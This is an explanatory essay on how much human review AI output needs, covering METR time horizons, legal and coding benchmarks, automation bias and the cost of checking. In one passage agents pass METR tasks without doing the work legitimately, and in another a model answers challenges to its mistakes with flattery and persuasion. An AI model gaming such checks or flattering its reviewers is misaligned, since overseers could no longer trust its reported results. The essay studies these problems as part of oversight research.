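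This greatly reduces the value of a second judge. In the hard task from earlier, 2% of attempts are right and the first judge accepts 5% of the wrong ones, so 71% of accepted answers are wrong. A second judge with the same error rate but independent mistakes would cut that to 11%. If the second judge instead accepted half of the wrong answers that the first had accepted, it would cut the share only to 55%.

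A second chatbot without search would be a weak safeguard for the lawyer, since it may well accept a plausible case that the first one invented. Access to a case-law database would give it evidence that the first chatbot lacked. It could then find that the case doesn't exist, or compare a real judgment with the draft's account of it, although the automatic judge that Fan and colleagues used sometimes got such comparisons wrong.

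## Which work still needs a person's judgement

When no program or second model can reliably accept or reject an answer, the usual advice is to keep a "human in the loop". The phrase covers three different jobs: choosing the goal, checking the result, and taking responsibility for it. A lawyer fighting an eviction, for example, does all three. She and her client decide to fight it, she reads the draft brief, and she signs it.

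Only validation depends mainly on what the model can do. Suppose the client would rather stay on good terms with the landlord than recover the full amount. However skilled a model was in law, it wouldn't know that unless the client said so. A model can help work out which claims would serve the client's aim, and better models will do this better, but the aim has to come from the client.

Responsibility depends even less on the model's ability. If the brief cites a false case, the court can penalise the lawyer who signed it and the client can sue her, but the chatbot has no licence that could be taken away. A more accurate model would make signing less risky, but the lawyer would still be responsible for the brief. A software company could agree to pay for errors in unreviewed work, though it would probably do so only once such errors were rare.

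OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work inside the company. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

### How long a task models can finish

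METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

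*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people will spend a week on a test.

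The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. But a systematic error in the human task times could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

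Success half the time is also too low a standard for most work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's horizon estimates for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80%. Across several models, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability can do tasks of only four to ten hours at 80%.

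METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why there is no official figure for 99%. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The type of curve that METR fits to its data does allow a rough calculation:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80% give a b of 2/3. The curve then gives a 99% success rate for tasks that take a person about 44 seconds.

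A model's exact time horizon means little. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A smooth curve relating task length to difficulty is therefore a poor guide to short tasks. Someone who needs 99% reliability also can't infer it from a horizon of a day or a week.

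A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could stop checking the tasks in the first group, but usually doesn't know whether a new task belongs to it.

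### How errors build up

Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If each of n steps succeeds with probability r, and nobody fixes a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability rⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

Repair changes this a great deal. If the model notices and fixes a share c of its errors, the probability becomes

[1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)]ⁿ

For 100 steps at 99% each, this gives:

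| Share of errors repaired | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A model that rechecks its work and fixes 90% of its errors is left with a tenth as many. However, rechecking can also spoil steps that were right. If the model also damaged 0.5% of its correct steps, its chance of success would drop from 90% to 55%.

Some evidence suggests that models repair their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, so a model that never recovered from an error would rarely finish one.

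The horizons are also a test of whether an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work. If it did, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). For the models with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that would be almost four hours, but the estimate was 1.5 hours. On a 96-hour task, the same assumption gives a 0.4% chance of success, while the fitted curve gives 20%. METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the 20% is a loose extrapolation.

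Assuming steady compounding therefore overestimates success on short tasks and probably underestimates it on long ones. Repair could explain why long tasks go better than expected, but not why short ones go worse. The simpler explanation for both is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it always got a third of the tasks right and always got another third wrong.

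Repair probably works better when something reveals the error. A coding agent gets an error message when its program crashes, but a lawyer's draft looks the same whether or not a higher court has overturned the main case it relies on. The evidence is much less encouraging when there is no such signal. The coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested mostly grew more confident as they worked, even on tasks they went on to fail.

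An agent's run can score as a success even though the agent didn't do the work legitimately. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours for this reason. METR uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, but several people check the flagged runs before METR publishes a result.

### Work that someone else has to accept

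METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Most jobs aren't like this. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their scores also fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes coding agents, is meant to measure that difference. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether the person who maintains a software project would accept the agent's change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading. An agent gets a real project and one reported problem, and its solution has to pass tests the agent can't see. The solution also has to meet requirements written by a maintainer, such as not breaking other features and following the project's conventions. A change that passes every test could still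 fail because it duplicates code the project already has.

The maintainer puts their judgement into the list before the agent starts, so grading needs less of it afterwards. This works well for a benchmark, but an ordinary project would need a new list for every change, and writing one can take as long as reading the code.

Law firms already assign work and then review it. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) models its tasks on this practice. In each task, the agent receives an instruction and a client's files, and must produce a piece of work for someone to review. A firm would review a junior lawyer's draft too, so the need for review doesn't show that a model is worse than a junior lawyer.

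The scores show that the review still matters. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* covers 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. A task passes only if the work meets every requirement and contains no material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. These are results for five models at their highest effort settings:

| Model | Requirements met | Tasks passed | Material hallucinations per task |
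|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law has the highest score of any model, and it still fails about four tasks in five. It meets 94.4% of the individual requirements, but small failures add up within a task, much as they do over a long series of steps. These figures would be consistent with each task having about 27 independent requirements, since 0.944²⁷ is about 0.21. To pass 90% of such tasks, the model would have to meet 99.6% of the requirements.

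Muse Spark 1.3 passes fewer than half as many tasks as Astra for Law, largely because it hallucinates often. But it meets more of the requirements, so a lawyer skimming its work might well prefer it.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports a separate run of Harvey's benchmark that grades only the requirements, without the hallucination rule. Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of requirements. GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely hallucinates on these tasks, scored about the same in both runs, at 16% and 15%. Muse Wonder Full scored 23% without the rule and 13% with it, and Grok 4.7 scored 18% and 9%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two runs used different judges and software, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher with the rule.

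All-or-nothing scoring makes the models look less useful than they are. A draft that meets 26 of 27 requirements could save a lawyer days of work if she can find the one it misses, but she has to read the whole draft to find it.

GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations, covers a much wider range of work. Artificial Analysis runs a version in which judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which. It converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, so a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. The ratings are a good way to choose between models, but they don't show an employer whether the winning work is good enough to use unchecked, because both pieces might be unacceptable.

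Employers' own tests give more direct evidence of which work still needs a person's judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two lead its index of general ability.

OpenAI's agents did better on some parts of its research than on others, a difference that a single reliability figure would hide. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

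Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues that such data undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to put the 80% horizon for real work at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the matching estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

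Part of that gap comes from comparing different people. METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to a task, and an engineer who knows the code might do in 15 minutes what takes a newcomer an hour or two. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. These differences could plausibly explain a factor of several, but they are less likely to explain the full factor of 33. Even if only half the gap is real, METR's horizons are a poor guide to how much work a company can leave unchecked.

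METR has begun to test judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers to use, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" for models a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast the gap will close.

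Progress may be slower here than in coding, where programs can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. When it takes an expert to tell good work from bad, developers have fewer and noisier rewards to train on, so the work that most needs human validation is also the hardest to train models to do well.

### What people added to two mathematical results

Research mathematics shows the division of labour between people and models more clearly than most fields, because models now find results that experts had sought for decades. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. Such an algorithm finds the cheapest way to connect a set of towns by cable, given the cost of every possible cable between them. Theirs is deterministic, which means it makes no random choices, and runs in linear time, which means the number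 of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network.

In a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes three researchers' account of how they got their result. They say GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

Verification mattered because running the algorithm can't prove the paper's claim. A test might show that it finds the cheapest connection in each of a million networks, but the claim covers every network of every size. Someone has to follow the argument or translate it into a form that a proof checker accepts. Simplifying and clarifying the argument lets other people check it, teach it and use its ideas elsewhere, though it doesn't change whether the theorem is true. A model could probably do much of this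 too, but readers would still have to judge whether they understood the argument.

The second case began on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

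A proof checker had already ruled out invalid steps, but the experts' acceptance still mattered because they could judge whether the proof used the right definition. Physicists had used quantum Yang–Mills theory for decades without an agreed mathematical construction of it, and a formal proof has to define what it means for the theory to exist. Judging that definition takes knowledge of the physics. A poor definition can make a problem trivial, as happened in the faulty formal version of the Hodge conjecture.

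The experts also drew on their knowledge of the history, since a formal proof does not record who first had an idea. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and the other members said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The result is also only half of the prize problem. The other half is to prove a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

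People still did all three jobs in these cases, but validation took less work. For the spanning-tree algorithm, the researchers had to check an argument. For Yang–Mills, the step-by-step checking was finished, and people mainly had to judge the definitions and the result's place in the field. Choosing the goal was easy in both cases because the problems were famous, but a mathematician deciding which new question deserves years of work has no list of famous problems to pick from.

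### Where people can stop checking

People can stop checking a model's output when a program checks everything that matters and someone has already approved what the program checks. For example, a program can check a formal proof once mathematicians agree on the statement being proved, or a deadline calculation once a lawyer has confirmed which time limit applies. People can also skip checking when mistakes are obvious and do little harm, as when someone asks for ten possible titles for a talk.

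Checking a random sample works well for large numbers of similar, low-stakes items. Suppose a model sorts 20,000 of a landlord's emails by subject for a lawyer. If she checks 300 at random and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, because if 1% were wrong, a sample that size would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time. There could still be almost 200 mistakes, which is fine for sorting but not if one overlooked email could decide the case.

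The calculation also assumes that she notices every error in the sample. If she caught only half of them, the same clean sample would support a limit of 2%. The result applies only to that model and that kind of email, so she needs a new sample for each new model or client.

For one-off work with serious consequences and no answer key, there is no known substitute for a competent person who examines the whole result. Examples include legal strategy, the design of a new experiment and the choice of a research direction. Checking a sample can't help when there is only one item, and a program can check only parts of it. Software can check the citations and quotations in the lawyer's brief, but she still has to decide whether each case helps her client and whether this judge is likely to accept the argument.

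## How well people catch a model's mistakes

Human checking helps only if the checker catches the model's mistakes. Courts have recorded many cases in which nobody caught them in time. In experiments, qualified people also miss many of the errors that researchers plant.

### False citations and a refunded report

Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects legal decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases are becoming less frequent, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mainly to better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

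These counts don't show how often review fails. They leave out false citations that a lawyer caught before filing and those that no court has noticed, and they include people who had no lawyer. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because looking up a case name won't expose a false quote or a false statement of law. A US appeals court warned in February that the problem now often takes these forms (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

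In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. Even a direct warning may not stop a lawyer from citing invented cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to do it again, then cited another invented case at the end of the next sentence.

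Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, reviewing a system that automates welfare penalties. Letters the department later released show that the report cited two books that didn't exist, as their supposed author confirmed. An outside academic spotted the errors, and a journalist took them to the department. Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

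Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The case shows that a firm can have a review process and still send out work that skipped it. It is poor evidence of how well people review AI output, since the proper review didn't take place.

### Automation bias

People who review a machine's output may trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

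The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
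| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts lost nearly half their accuracy. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

Errors in a language model's advice can worsen doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even when the doctors have been trained to use AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on such use. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's normal advice, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic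 reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. An earlier trial of 50 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, made that comparison and found no statistically significant improvement in their reasoning with a language model over their usual resources.

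Reviewing a draft resembles the lawyer's situation more than taking advice on a diagnosis does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 programmers using a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

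Time spent on a task was a much better guide than confidence to whether a programmer had fixed the defect. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't prove that spending longer would have helped, because fixing a defect also takes time. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

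People can also trust a model too little, and rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 serious alerts that a language model had sent to clinicians. The panel rated 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases. The panel judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

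### Whether the pair beats the model

A person working with a model could in principle do better than either alone, by accepting the model's good answers and rejecting its bad ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to test this. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

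Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse, with a g of −0.54. One experiment they cite found both effects with the same kind of interface:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

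Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but generative AI has produced the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers and found that people working with AI had an effect size (g) of 0.53 compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with the better of people alone or AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

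These findings give strong reason to doubt that adding a person always helps. They don't show that the lawyer should file a brief without reading it, because a rare mistake that barely changes an average score can still ruin a case. As models improve, though, a reviewer who could once correct them may start making their answers worse.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

A better model makes fewer mistakes, which gives a reviewer less reason to look closely. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long someone should spend checking a draft if the only aim is to save time overall. The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is

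1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. If a share q of drafts have a defect, the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here c is the time lost if a defect gets through, and R is the time needed to repair one. Below the threshold q†, checking isn't worth the time at all. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600, so q† is about 0.85%:

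| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Defects caught | Drafts released with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Even an ideal reviewer would catch a smaller share of the defects as they became rarer. In the first two rows, the better model saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through.

Real reviewers are also subject to what psychologists call the prevalence effect, which is that people are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people labelling data. In one experiment, when only 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

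Attention can also fade quickly after a success. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A better model can leave fewer errors overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose it cuts the number of wrong answers per 1,000 from 100 to 10, while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. Uncaught errors drop from 20 to 6. But the reviewer now reads 250 answers for each error caught, compared with 12 or 13 before, and may reasonably wonder whether the review is worth doing.

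### Reviewing the least confident answers

Reviewers can save effort by checking only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in whatever they read. Reading everything leaves 20 errors. If the 300 lowest-confidence answers contain 70 of the errors, reading only those cuts the work by 70%, but it catches 56 errors and leaves 44.

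The general formula is

errors left = E × (1 − s × r)

where E is the number of errors, s is the share of them among the reviewed answers, and r is the reviewer's catch rate. The saving depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Errors among the 300 reviewed | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (as in a random 300) | 24 | 76 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 | 56 | 44 |
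| 90 | 72 | 28 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 |

If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, the 70-error row corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence accurately had an AUROC of 0.69. With that model, about 54 errors would be among the 300 reviewed answers, and 57 errors would remain after the review.

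Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability.

The calculation may understate the benefit of directed review, because it assumes that the reviewer is equally alert in both cases. Errors make up 23% of the 300 answers but only 10% of the full set, so the prevalence effect should be weaker in directed review. If reading all 1,000 answers reduced the reviewer's catch rate to 56%, full review would also leave 44 errors.

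The main weakness of reviewing only flagged cases is that nobody checks the model's confident errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to flag likely payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. People reviewed the flagged cases, with or without an ordinary review of other cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review brought 25. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review helped most when the flags were least reliable.

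### Which remedies help

There is some direct evidence that showing reviewers where a model may be wrong helps them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

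The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed. Other models may also recognise deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, since models often make the same mistakes. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

Understating a model's error rate can make a reviewer miss its mistakes. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs in which 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When told that the rate was 3%, it made no checks on 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% claim as unverified barely helped. The experiment used one model and no people, but customers may also check less when a company advertises a low error rate.

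Links to sources should help because they make checking easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. But links help only if people open them, and a tidier display can make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that showed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

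As with model judges, a second human reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the first. Two lawyers reading the same fluent draft may well overlook the same false precedent, so it would be better for one of them to research the point before seeing the draft.

How reviewers combine their opinions also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that extra opinions usually reduced misses, but not when each person missed more than half the targets. If three people each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. Investigating anything that at least one of them flags would reduce that to 22%, but would also produce more false alarms.

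Asking a chatbot to defend its answer is a poor substitute for a second opinion. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes. As they pushed back more, its replies relied more on persuasion, including flattery.

Random audits catch few errors, but they help estimate how many other checks miss. In the directed-review example, the 700 unread answers contain 30 errors. A random sample of 100 of those answers would contain about four, enough to warn the reviewer that high-confidence answers can still be wrong. Audits also give people a reason to check. According to a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers skipped validation mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

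An audit can also show when people can stop checking, as with the lawyer's sample of emails. An auditor would need to see 352 drafts in a row without a defect to be 95% confident that a model's defect rate was below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%.

### When checking costs more than doing the work

Checking wastes time when the check, plus the repairs, takes longer than doing the task from scratch. Lijo illustrates this with figures from OpenAI's GDPval tasks. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 produced in about 4.5 minutes. If the expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch, the average time in minutes is

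4.5 + 109 + (1 − a) × 404

where a is the share of drafts that the expert accepts. This comes to less than 404 only if a is above 28%. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If that was also the acceptance rate, the expert would need 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. Newer models should do better, but with the same review time even a perfect one would make the work at most 3.7 times as fast.

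The calculation assumes that the review finds every problem. Lijo also accounts for problems that the review misses, using an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each and produced 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 people. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245) to correct.

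How much time a chatbot saves the lawyer depends on the task. If she already knows which statute governs her client's claim, asking for the time limit saves almost nothing, because she would have to check the answer in the section she would have read anyway. A chatbot could save her much more time by searching thousands of cases for one with similar facts. Finding the case herself could take days, while reading the judgment to confirm that it helps might take an hour.
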